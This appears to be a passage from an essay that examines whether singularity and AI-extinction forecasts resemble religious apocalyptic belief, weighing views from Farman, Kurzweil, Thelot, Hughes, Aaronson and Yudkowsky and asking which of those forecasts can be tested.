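The anthropologist Abou Farman studied the movement by talking to its members and critics, including at the 2009 summit. In his essay "The Intelligent Universe", published in *Maisonneuve* in 2010, he argued that the movement offers a purpose in the cosmos, which scientists stopped looking for long ago. In 1874 the physicist John Tyndall promised that science would take "the entire domain of cosmological theory" away from theology. Scientists did explain much of the cosmos, but human beings came to seem insignificant in it.

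Kurzweil puts people back at the centre by claiming, at the end of his 2005 book, that the universe has the same purpose as our lives, which is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge. Farman thought this appealed especially to people who had lost faith in politics, because it let them hope to improve the world by rearranging atoms instead of society. He later wrote *On Not Dying* (2020), about people who hope science will abolish death.

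A reader's comment in Maisonneuve's *Intelligent Reactions to 'The Intelligent Universe'* is blunter: "these folks believe what they believe because they believe it". That is unfair to Kurzweil, who filled his book with graphs of computer performance, but no such graph could show what the universe is for.

Farman's explanation fits people who hope intelligence will fill the universe much better than it fits people who expect superintelligent machines to kill everyone, since that forecast offers little comfort.

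### Who believes what

The table compares five leading figures on the features that critics mention most often.

| Belief | Good | Vinge | Moravec | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coming break in history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New bodies for people | No | Possible | Yes | Yes | Hoped for |
| Personal immortality | No | Possible | Yes | Yes | Hoped for |
| A chosen few | No | No | No | No | Partly, in his early work |
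| A purpose for the universe | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |

All five expect a break in history, but so did people who correctly expected the industrial revolution to change everything. The other features are more distinctively religious, and Good has none of them. He hoped an ultraintelligent machine would help the human race survive, but he didn't promise any individual a longer life. Vinge thought people might merge with machines, but he feared the result at least as much as he hoped for it.

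Yudkowsky's early writing gave a small group of clever people the job of making the singularity go well. He thought the outcome would be the same for everyone, so they were a chosen few only in the sense that they would build it. Kurzweil fits every row except the one about a chosen few, since he expects the technology to become cheap enough for nearly everybody. The comparison with religion is therefore strongest for Kurzweil and Moravec, and for Tsiolkovsky and Teilhard, who openly based their hopes on a cosmic will or on God.

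### Can a resemblance refute a forecast?

Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), applies the comparison with religion to people who warn about AI. It describes a six-stage pattern: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a danger to humanity's survival, a rescue by a higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, the trials include mass unemployment, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to give a superintelligence human values.

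Thelot infers from these similarities that policymakers can give the warnings less weight and that the warnings mainly reveal very old fears. This doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed one's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. A government deciding whether to pay for such work should look at the asteroid's path, even if the story sounds like the Book of Revelation.

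Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which people have expected the end of the world. This is a better argument, because a long record of failure is a reason to doubt the next prediction. But most of those forecasters relied on scripture, so their failures are weak evidence about a forecast based on measurements of machines. The list also couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to add it.

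The pattern doesn't fit the most pessimistic forecasts well either. In Jewish and Christian thought, an apocalypse leads to a better world, as a book extract in ThePrint explains. Someone who expects machines to kill everyone predicts the disaster but not the better world, although Yudkowsky hopes for a wonderful future if people can avoid extinction.

Thelot ends by asking who will be saved. AI systems already treat some groups worse than others, and the rich may well be the first to get any life-extending technology. This is a serious concern about fairness, but its importance depends on the technology working, which Thelot's argument was meant to make us doubt.

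In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, James Hughes suggests a more careful use of the comparison with religion. Movements that expect a sudden transformation of the world tend to misjudge the size of a danger and become fatalistic about it, so people can check their own forecasts for these mistakes. For instance, a company leader who calls superintelligence inevitable may have slipped into fatalism, and we can ask what evidence supports the claim.

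### Possible but far away

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, judged the forecast on its merits in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He shared Kurzweil's wish to end disease and death, and agreed that machines should get rights if they asked for them with originality and wit. He also accepted that the singularity, or "Rapture of the Nerds", was compatible with known physics and might happen if humanity survived long enough.

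His main doubt was about timing. Researchers could not yet answer much easier questions about intelligence, and he thought they might discover on the way that copying brains into computers was the wrong goal. He had learned from his own work in AI how to make robots pass a football, but little about the nature of intelligence. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. According to Geraci, most contributors to a special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum* that year similarly thought that a computer could match the brain in principle, but not for centuries.

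Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge, because not knowing how to build an AI doesn't mean that it is far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off.

Events have favoured Yudkowsky's reply. Eighteen years later, AI systems were solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Aaronson had allowed for surprises, but his guess of centuries or millennia now looks much too long.

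He also doubted that future minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, and this argument has lasted better. Given enough time and memory, any computer above a fairly low threshold can do what any other can, so we might be able to follow a superintelligence's history in "extreme slow motion". But following one hour of its thoughts could take longer than a human lifetime.

### Which parts can anyone check?

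Some religious forecasts have dates and can be tested, though believers in the singularity often say this is what sets their own forecasts apart. In 1970 Hal Lindsey, a popular American evangelical writer, argued that the biblical prophecies about the end of the world could come true within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948, but they had not come true by 1988.

It matters more whether people can agree on a test beforehand and check progress before the final date. Lindsey could treat almost any war or alliance as a sign that he was right. Predictions about machine ability can be much stricter, because a sceptic and a believer can choose a set of mathematics problems today and count how many a machine solves next year. It also helps if someone other than the forecaster judges the predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate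 in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower.

The hope of living as software is only partly testable. If surgeons copied a brain into a computer, they could check whether the copy had the original person's memories and behaved like them. But Jon Lebkowsky objected in the 2012 discussion with Doctorow and Stross that the original person would not survive through even a faithful copy. Moravec thought they would, because he identified a person with the pattern in the brain. The copy would behave the same way whoever was right, so testing it could not settle the disagreement. Nor could anyone confirm that a person was immortal, since someone who had lived for a thousand years might still die the next day.

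Nobody can test the claim that the universe exists to become intelligent, because no observation would count against it. If our descendants filled every galaxy they could reach with thinking machines, Kurzweil could say that the universe had fulfilled its purpose. If they died out first, he could say that some other civilisation would do it.
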